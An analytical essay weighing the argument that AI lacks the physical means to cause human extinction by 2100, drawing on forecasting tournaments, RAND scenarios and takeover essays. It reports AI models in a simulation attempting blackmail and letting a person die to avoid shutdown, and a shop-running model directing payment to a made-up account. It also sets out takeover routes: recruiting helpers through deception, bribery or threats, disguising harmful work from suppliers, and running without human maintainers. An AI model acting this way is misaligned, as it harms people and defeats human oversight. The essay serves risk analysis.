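# The objection that AI lacks the physical means to cause human extinction by 2100

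## What the forecasters said about AI and the physical world

The physical-means objection is that artificial intelligence (AI) could not cause human extinction this century, because software cannot kill everyone on Earth unless it controls capable robots and the power plants, factories and supply lines that keep them running. The objection has three premises: that extinction takes large-scale physical action, that an AI without robots could not carry out that action, and that the robots will not come before 2100.

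Forecasters made arguments of this kind in two projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the first, a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. In the second, in 2023, a smaller number of people from both groups spent two months trying to find out why they disagreed.

### The 2022 tournament

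The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear or climate risk, or on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Hadshar, in the institute's post on the AI forecasts, reverses the two headcounts. This must be a mistake, because the tables in the same post list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, and the full tournament report also lists 80 experts.

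Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organizers then sorted them into teams, which debated the forecasts and wrote a joint wiki page. Each page gave the strongest case for the team's median forecast, the reasoning behind any higher and lower forecasts that the team found plausible, and the disagreements that remained. Participants could win prizes for good rationales. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

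Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but feedback on existential risk forecasts comes very slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted their peers' forecasts most accurately got the highest scores.

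The medians below come from Hadshar's post. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes the world population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
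| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is more than five times as high. If the two groups had disagreed only about whether an AI could reach the last survivors, they would have agreed about catastrophe. But killing 800 million people also takes physical means, so doubt about those means could have lowered both of the superforecasters' estimates.

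In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Full substitution for human labor would presumably include much manual work, so the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction at only 1% even in a world with something like robot labor, although the looser second half of the definition makes it hard to know what participants had in mind.

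Participants with high reciprocal scores gave even lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) gave 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

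### Logistics, remote people and armies

Several teams described physical obstacles to extinction. According to team 339, perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is "incredibly difficult." Because an AI would have to spend enormous resources tracking people down, the team thought extinction would happen only if an AI explicitly aimed for it. Team 337 pointed out that some eight billion people are widely dispersed and tend to adapt to drastic change. Some members of team 341 thought the logistics made even the 10% threshold very unlikely.

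Several teams pointed to people who live in remote places. Team 344 cited two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. Team 343 compared such groups to raccoons, which an AI would not bother to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. Team 339 argued that a "paperclip maximizer," a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw material. These arguments are mostly about motive, so they don't apply to an AI that has a reason to kill remote people or that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else. Team 342 wrote that one isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive. That may be true in the ordinary sense, but if only a tribe of a few hundred people survived, the tournament would count that as extinction because its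 threshold was 5,000.

Team 336 argued instead that an AI that had decided to kill everyone would first need to take over "semiconductor supply chains, mining, robot manufacturing," and that people would fight back while it tried. The team listed the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as possible opponents. The team's is the only passage Hadshar quotes that mentions making robots, though other teams brought up nanobots and small armed drones as weapons. Team 336 did not claim that an AI could never build the robots, but argued that building them would take time and attract attention, and that governments with large militaries would use that time to resist.

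Team 343 came closer to the physical-means objection when it considered particular weapons. It wrote that an AI would need many laboratory experiments to create a new pathogen, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build and deploy a pathogen able to kill a tenth of humanity, especially without "the cooperation of the targets of its attack." The team had a similar doubt about nanomachines, which an AI might design but someone or something would still have to manufacture in quantity. These doubts are about labor and facilities, and they leave open what happens if people do cooperate, knowingly or not.

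Other forecasters expected that AI would never be given control of dangerous equipment. A member of team 344 wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough." The same team argued that nuclear warfare already involves long delays, so an AI's speed would add risk without any benefit. Some on team 338 disagreed, noting that militaries want faster responses to a suspected nuclear attack and may hand more of the decision to machines to get them. Team 339 thought that people would give up control of key systems for convenience. This disagreement is about what people will let AI control, so better robots would not settle it.

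The rationales in Hadshar's summary include the claims about logistics, dispersal, resistance and restricted access, but not the argument that extinction requires advanced robots and that such robots are unlikely by 2100. The emphasis on AI's physical capabilities comes from the follow-up study.

### The follow-up study

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

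The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each skeptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which they had to summarize each other's views. They were looking for "cruxes," questions whose answers, preferably known by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the risk.

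The main question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. (The XPT's definition is looser in one respect, since a population that fell to 4,000 and later recovered would count there but not here.) The skeptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of the concerned group's shift seems to have come from persuasion. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said the reason was growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public. The organizers picked participants for their low and high estimates, so the medians do not represent the views of superforecasters or AI researchers in general.

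The skeptics and the concerned participants largely agreed about AI's future cognitive abilities. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But Rosenberg and colleagues report that some skeptics thought "strong physical capabilities" would also matter for doing severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would probably still require humans. A skeptic with the alias Flint wrote in the closing survey, "We first need super-sentient AIs with major physical penetration in our lives." Another, Ash, wrote that "Technology development and deployment require time and iteration." Rosenberg and colleagues group both remarks under the argument that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if such AI emerges eventually.

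In this form the objection is largely about timing, which fits the skeptics' other answers. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

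The skeptics had other reasons for their 0.12% forecast besides the physical argument. They thought that too many separate things would have to go wrong, that nobody had shown why an AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and that humans would probably solve the control problem. The difficulty of reaching the last survivors also did not account for most of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would not require reaching remote tribes, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

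### The quality of the debate

Some XPT participants thought poorly of the tournament's discussions. In comments collected under Hadshar's post, one recalled a teammate who held that existential catastrophe could not happen unless God decided to end the world, and said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, thought that the organizers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and that many of his fellow superforecasters took recent AI progress for another round of hype. But one participant found that the best exchanges came in the later stages, after some people had stopped paying attention.

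In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of waiting more than a week for feedback and of teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. All of this is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to comment, but their accounts agree with one another. The problems they describe probably affected the written arguments more than the medians, because a few absurd answers barely move a median, whereas a wiki page written by a third of a team records little of what the others thought.

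Poor discussion might also explain why so few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. The follow-up study tested the simpler explanation that the sides had not understood each other. At the end, each participant named the three best arguments on both sides, and these summaries largely matched what the other camp had written for itself. Concerned participants readily granted, for instance, that killing everyone is very hard. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though a few people still felt misunderstood.

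Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, which seems fair. The evidence is weaker for the physical-means objection in particular, because none of the concerned participants' summaries that they quote mentions robots or an AI's need for physical capabilities of its own. The concerned group had room for only three arguments and may have left this one out as minor, or they may never have recognized it as distinct from the general point that killing everyone is hard.

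## Does extinction require large-scale physical action?

Stated more exactly, the three premises of the physical-means objection are:

1. To cause human extinction by 2100, an AI would have to take large, sustained physical action against people who live all over the world and resist.
2. An AI without capable robots and its own infrastructure could not carry out that action.
3. AI systems will not have such robots and infrastructure by 2100.

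It follows that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction by 2100. The exact probability depends on how sure one is of the premises. Someone who is 90% sure of each leaves up to a 30% chance that at least one is false. A forecast as low as the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore requires either near-certainty about the premises or another reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction, such as the lack of a motive. The premises about robots matter only if extinction requires large-scale physical action.

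### Catastrophe, extinction and takeover

An AI could kill a great many people without causing extinction. A catastrophe in the XPT's sense, for example, could leave about seven billion people alive. An AI takeover might not kill many people either, because the term means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly separate extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost their influence over the future. They argue that evidence for one of these outcomes does not by itself establish another, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. Likewise, a skeptic who shows that an AI could not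 kill everyone has not yet shown that it could not take over.

In the XPT, extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive out of eight billion, or fewer than one in 1.6 million. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000, which is still above the threshold. A forecaster can therefore believe that AI might well kill almost everyone and still give extinction a very low probability.

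### The last survivors

Skeptics in the follow-up study named places where people might survive. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one, Claire, who pointed to Iqaluit, the capital of Nunavut in Canada, which has nearly 10,000 inhabitants and no road to the outside. Iqaluit alone could keep the population above the XPT's threshold, but it gets most of its fuel and food by air or sea. Ike's example of Papua New Guinea is stronger. By Ike's figures, about three quarters of its people live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than seven million could survive there even if world trade stopped. An XPT team had also mentioned uncontacted tribes, whose roughly ten thousand members would be enough to exceed the threshold.

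Ike thought that communication was good enough, and the planet large enough, for some people to be warned of a disaster and isolate themselves before it reached them. Gus added that thinking of a way to cause extinction might be easier than carrying it out, and that computing power might not help as much with the latter.

Like some of the XPT teams, the skeptics doubted that an AI would bother to hunt survivors down. Kim argued that the more powerful an AI is, the less it needs to exterminate people, so the systems most likely to succeed are the least likely to try. This is a good argument against a deliberate hunt for survivors, but it overlooks that a more powerful AI would also need less effort to kill them.

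### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

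Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because there are too few warheads to target everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. The team took pandemics more seriously. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. According to passages from the RAND report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they did not rule it out.

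Ordinary climate change did not meet the test either, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that releasing less of these gases, by weight, than the plastic people make each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" and said it might falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play.

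The climate scenario supports one half of premise 1 and undermines the other. Producing that much gas would be an enormous industrial project, so extinction would still take large-scale physical action. But nobody would have to find the people of Iqaluit or rural Papua New Guinea. Living far apart protects people from an attacker who has to go from place to place, but not if the whole planet becomes too hot.

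The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running once its human maintainers were gone. The condition about physical systems is close to premise 1, but it does not mention robots, and an AI could in principle meet it by taking control of existing plants.

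The team mostly judged the scenarios behind the four conditions one at a time, which may make extinction look harder to cause than it is. The Sociable quotes the researchers as acknowledging that a capable adversary might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to kill almost everyone. They also noted that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

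### Extinction without a hunt

An AI might also kill everyone without meaning to. In Hadshar's summary of the XPT debates, some forecasters suggested that AI systems might use up resources that people need, cool the planet until it is uninhabitable, or fight one another and kill humans as collateral damage. Even Ike, a skeptic, compared this to the many species that humans have wiped out without intending to.

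Vermeer disagrees and writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. For the climate scenario, the team reasoned that an AI would have to hide production on that scale from human observers, which takes intent. That is a good reason as long as people can stop the production. An AI that had already taken over would not need to hide it, and might change the atmosphere for a purpose unrelated to people. So extinction as a side effect seems plausible mainly after a takeover, which leaves the question of how much physical action a takeover requires.

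The Existential Risk Observatory thinks an AI could take control with far less physical action than extinction would require. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the group points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI is in control, the group argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period.

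The example shows that a conqueror can win without killing many people, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could plainly bomb more cities. An AI would need a comparable threat or a way to gain control without one. The argument also allows for any length of time, so it offers little support for a forecast that ends in 2100. A comment under the post defends the argument by saying that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans, which is a reason to worry about eventual extinction but not about extinction this century.

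The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. Several concerned participants in the follow-up study made the same point. Ume expected a superintelligence to think of strategies that no human could. Riley thought that in a very advanced civilization, "the equivalent of a small lab" might be able to cause extinction, which would make premise 1 false.

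It is hard to know how much weight to give technologies that nobody can describe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, conceded in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks and calls such arguments "sci-fi." Hank, in the follow-up study, thought that existing technology could kill 60% of humanity but that full extinction would take weapons that do not yet exist. The possibility of unknown technology is a reason not to be certain of premise 1. But it gives little indication of how likely such weapons are by 2100, and someone would still have to develop and build them.

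Pascal, a concerned participant, gave a reply that does not depend on a secret weapon. If an existential catastrophe happens, Pascal expects a long build-up to come first. AI raises world economic growth to 15% a year, and one to ten years later to more than 100%. After another one to ten years, it has the capacity to cause the catastrophe. By then, few people would still live in inaccessible places, perhaps because development that the public welcomed had drawn the others away, and the AI would know in detail where the remaining few were.

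In a forum discussion, Pascal asked Flint and Claire whether it would change their forecasts if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would. Claire, who had been comparing people to ants, thought that humans might get rid of ants too if it took so few resources. Pascal would lower their own forecast if extermination would always be difficult for any AI.

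Pascal then estimated when causing extinction might take only 0.1% of the AI's resources. If the world economy grew 15% a year for 30 years, it would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal thought that extinction would probably still take more than 0.1% without radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that 0.1% would be enough. But 0.1% of that larger economy is more than two and a half times everything the world produces today. Pascal's AI would therefore still act on a vast physical scale, so premise 1 largely holds under the build-up argument. The dispute with the skeptics is over whether AI could come to control that much industry before 2100.

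### Starting a catastrophe and finishing it

The XPT forecasts roughly indicate how much the possibility of some people surviving a catastrophe affected forecasters' estimates of extinction. The table shows each group's median forecast for extinction divided by its median for catastrophe, using the figures in Hadshar's post.

| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
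| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

For 2100, the experts' estimate for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters', but their share is only 1.4 times as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives the eightfold gap over extinction, which suggests that the groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether it would kill everyone. For 2050, the experts' catastrophe estimate is 6.8 times as high and their share is 5.4 times as high, so both contribute almost equally to the gap. Perhaps the superforecasters thought that the means to kill everyone would arrive only late in the century, which would fit the physical-means objection. But people are bad at choosing between very small probabilities, so I would not put much weight on the columns for earlier years.

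The same forecasts show that the superforecasters expected dispersal to protect people less from AI than from other dangers. For nuclear war, their median probability of extinction by 2100 is about 2% of their median probability of catastrophe. The share is about 1% for engineered pathogens but 18% for AI, presumably because an AI, unlike a bomb or a virus, could keep pursuing the survivors or find new ways to reach them.

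These shares are rough, because dividing one median by another does not necessarily give the median share. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.4%. Dividing the median for extinction (0.4%) by the median for catastrophe (2%) gives 20%, but the forecasters' own shares are 50%, 1% and 4%, with a median of 4%.

The follow-up study suggests a larger disagreement about whether an AI that killed most people would go on to kill the rest. Pascal noticed that the concerned participants thought an AI was about as likely to kill 99.9% of humanity as 60%, while the skeptics thought 60% was about ten times as likely as 99.9%. The study's medians fit this. The skeptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe is about an eighth of their 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity, while the concerned group's 20% is almost two thirds of their 32%.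 These shares are not directly comparable with the XPT's because the two projects asked about different outcomes. Even so, the groups' shares differed by a factor of only about five, while their estimates for the death of more than 60% of humanity differed by a factor of 32.

Pascal reasoned that any AI able to kill 60% of people would be smart enough to wait until it could kill everyone. This assumes that the AI itself is planning the attack. Blake and Dean, both skeptics, were thinking partly of people using AI as a weapon, who would usually want to kill their enemies and survive themselves.

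Blake also discussed the question in a video call with Wesley, a concerned participant. Blake had put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1%. When Wesley brought up the "worst catastrophe ever, but very far short of extinction," Blake put that at 1.5%. Wesley took this to mean that they disagreed mostly about how soon something able to kill everyone would exist, and much less about how hard people are to kill. Blake said it was "a mix," which seems right. Blake's forecast rose 15-fold once the catastrophe no longer had to end in extinction, but it would have to rise about another 21-fold to match the concerned group's 32% for the death of more than 60% of humanity.

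Wesley then asked whether Blake would expect everyone to die, or still think people are too hard to kill, if a far more intelligent species arrived on Earth and wanted an atmosphere without oxygen. Blake did not answer directly, and would not choose between the view that vastly more capable AI might turn out fine and the view that it would be dangerous but would come after 2100. Elsewhere in the study, Blake mentioned a forecast of 4% for extinction by 2200 on another platform. That question may have covered causes other than AI, but the jump from 0.1% suggests that Blake's number was low in large part because of the 2100 deadline.

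## Could people do the physical work for an AI?

The concerned participants replied to premise 2 that an AI without robots could have people do the work. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Quentin, who thought that humans could act for an AI "either intentionally or via bribery/blackmail" and that an AI could do many other things directly through computer systems. Quentin also thought that in many scenarios people lose control "without needing robotics." Vincent thought that even an AI worse than people at moving around could wipe out most or all of humanity. It would break into computers, copy itself onto them and obtain a biological weapon, either through "cloud labs," which run experiments for remote customers, or by manipulating people into sending pathogens.

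Ume, also in the concerned group, gave the objection more credit. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Ume wrote that intelligence might not be enough and that an AI might need "more data, energy, robot bodies." The other concerned participants left robots out of their summaries.

### A headquarters on human property

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had already set out a fuller version of the reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He assumes that AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity together and asks only whether they could. He also assumes that they have no bodies and are no smarter than people, but that each can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He therefore estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same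 computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce 5 to 10% as large as the world's working-age population.

People could still switch off the computers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters," property where they could safely run servers and factories. To get one, they would recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once AIs were in charge. The AIs would give these allies inventions to sell or instructions for making money. The allies would then rent servers and acquire property in their own names, so the authorities would see only property held by people.

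Most of what these allies do is legal and unremarkable, which makes the scenario more believable than one that starts with recruiting killers. But the allies mainly help the AIs get started. Later, the AIs set up robots to build military equipment, or work with people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. The Cold Takes essay also mentions biological weapons and taking over other people's equipment, but much of it describes only how an AI could manage without robots at first.

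Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more directly on biology in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one scenario in the book has a superintelligent AI explore many ways of gaining power, then design and release a highly contagious virus that seems mild. Because a virus spreads on its own, this plan needs far fewer accomplices than a war would, but somebody still has to make the virus and release it.

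### Paying people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for jobs such as walking dogs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that 130 people applied overnight after the launch and that the number of registered workers later approached 600,000.

Many people are evidently willing to take orders from software, or at least curious about it, but registrations are weak evidence of how much work there is. Gizmodo doubted that AI agents were posting the tasks on their own. One supposed job, holding a sign, was really a contest that paid only the top three entrants. Liteplo, one of the site's founders, posted an example of a real company using the service, but Liteplo worked for that company. Gizmodo had found only one person who claimed to have completed a task and been paid.

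Anthropic's Project Vend was a more careful test of a model's ability to direct physical work. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, restocked the shelves. The model lost money, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account it had made up. Newer models did better in a second phase. But the workers had agreed to take part and knew what they were putting on the shelves, so the project is better evidence about whether AI can run a business than about whether it can recruit people for something harmful.

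To hire people, an AI would also need money and a way to pay them. Banks check their customers' identities, and payment companies look for suspicious transfers. A human ally could pass the identity check on the AI's behalf, so these controls would probably slow an AI down more than stop it. The larger problem is that people are harder to hire for more harmful jobs. Plenty of people will hold a sign for a stranger, but someone offered money to grow a dangerous virus will probably want to know why, and may refuse or call the police.

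### Persuading people

An AI might gain more committed helpers through persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment in which 900 people each debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as a human.

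Hackenburg and colleagues ran three much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They found that personal information mattered less than how developers trained and instructed a model. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

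Both projects measured opinions. Someone whose support for a policy rises by a few points has taken no risk and done no work, so this is weak evidence that an AI could talk people into a serious crime, let alone one that would kill their own families. But an AI would not need to persuade the average person. If it talked to 100 million people and one in a million agreed to help, it would have 100 helpers, which might be enough to make a pathogen but not to run a mine.

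Some people might not need much persuading to do the physical work for an AI. The follow-up study asked about three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100. The skeptics' median probabilities were 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause it, 0.02% for an AI causing it on purpose, and 0.01% for an accident. The concerned group's medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%, respectively. The skeptics' figures are too small and too close together to prove much, but their order makes sense for people who doubt that software can act physically, because a person who wants to kill everyone can do the physical work.

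Nine of the ten skeptics who answered would also become more concerned if, by 2030, an AI had autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election. The median skeptic would then raise their forecast for existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.5%. The skeptics didn't expect manipulation on this scale, and their median probability for it was 0.4%.

AI might also protect people from persuasion. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that an AI trying to persuade someone would have to get past that person's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and work like a spam filter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break LeCun's argument, and those of other podcast guests, into premises. They classified the claim that assistants will keep up with attackers as a forecast, and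 the claim that assistants will block the attacks as a causal belief.

Stella, a concerned participant in the follow-up study, similarly argued on the skeptics' behalf that even a superintelligent AI might fail to break into military computers if many other AIs, nearly as capable, had an interest in stopping it. Both defenses depend on the other AIs staying on people's side, and Karnofsky's scenario assumes they don't.

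### Deceiving and threatening people

An AI would not have to persuade anyone to do harm if it could hide what the work was for. It could split a project into parts that each look harmless and order them from different suppliers. During the Second World War, the US government kept most workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from knowing that they were enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. But Oak Ridge had fences, guards and wartime secrecy laws, and Soviet spies still learned about the bomb project.

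Without such protection, an AI would find a small job much easier to disguise than a large one. A few laboratories might be enough to make a pathogen, although the work would probably take many attempts, and each would give someone another chance to ask questions. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA often screen their orders too. Making the heat-trapping gases in RAND's climate scenario would take whole chemical plants, where far more people could notice that something was wrong.

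An AI might be able to use threats to get work from people who would otherwise refuse. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 AI models in simulations where they handled email for fictional companies. In one, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Salib (2025) writes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt blackmail, and that in some simulations leading models let a person die to avoid shutdown or replacement.

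The researchers had given the models the compromising information and left them few other options. The models were also trying to prevent a single decision, which is easier than forcing someone to do months of skilled work. The longer a threat has to last, the more chances the victim has to confess or go to the police. Blackmail therefore seems most useful against someone who can give an AI a lot of help with one order. Karnofsky suggests political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

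### Giving an AI authority

If an institution puts an AI in charge, people may follow the AI's instructions because that is their job. Karnofsky expects companies to involve AIs in high-level decisions because it is profitable, and thinks AIs may also operate cars, robots and military drones. An AI with that much authority could have thousands of people working for it without bribing or deceiving any of them, at least until it asked for something plainly harmful.

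An AI could also use things people have already built. Hadshar quotes a story from XPT team 341 in which a military develops a self-improving computer virus and trains it to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war. The virus passes its test, then attacks for real on 1 May, when military parades provide cover. The story is fanciful, especially in having the virus attack because it wants to prove itself, but the virus needs no new help from people, who had already built the missiles for their own reasons. Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, as the RAND team found, so this is a better answer to doubts about catastrophe than about extinction.

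People who give an AI authority can take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not by itself mean losing control, since people may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. Some skeptics also doubted that institutions would hand over so much authority. The skeptics' median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. But the skeptics put the chance of powerful AI existing by then at 90%, so they still thought wide deployment more likely than not.

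### Who would keep the power on?

The skeptics' best answer builds on XPT team 343's doubt that an AI could count on its targets to cooperate. Anyone who helps an AI to kill everyone is one of those targets, and will stop helping when they find out. The plan would also kill the people who run the power plants and make the chips that the AI depends on, so the AI would soon shut down unless it had replacements for them.

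In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss what it would take to avoid this. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep growing their own population without any physical or mental work from people. They would have to maintain their power plants, repair their machines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. Cotra is much more worried about AI than the skeptics, but she thinks self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for AI systems to carry out full extinction. RAND's condition that an AI be able to run without human maintainers is similar but less demanding, because it does not require growth.

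Lee thinks an AI might lack the necessary knowledge as well as the machinery. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

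Cotra's second answer assumes that the AI has time to experiment. Existing chips would last for years, so an AI could keep running through a long halt in chip production. Electricity is more urgent, because most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks without maintenance. An AI with its own power supply could last much longer, but only if it could also do the repairs.

### Waiting, keeping workers, or not caring

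An AI could wait until it had robots before killing anyone, and people might help build the robots. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligent AIs controlling robots that weld and build, perhaps after first coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Kokotajlo expects strong pressure to do this, because whoever first builds an economy of AI-run robots will gain enormous economic and military advantages. If he is right, an AI could tell the workers the truth about the job and would only need to deceive them about what would happen afterward.

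Waiting has risks for an AI, since people might discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. If an AI would have to wait, the skeptics are also right about much of premise 2, and the argument moves to premise 3. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the wait would be. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, which is still before 2100.

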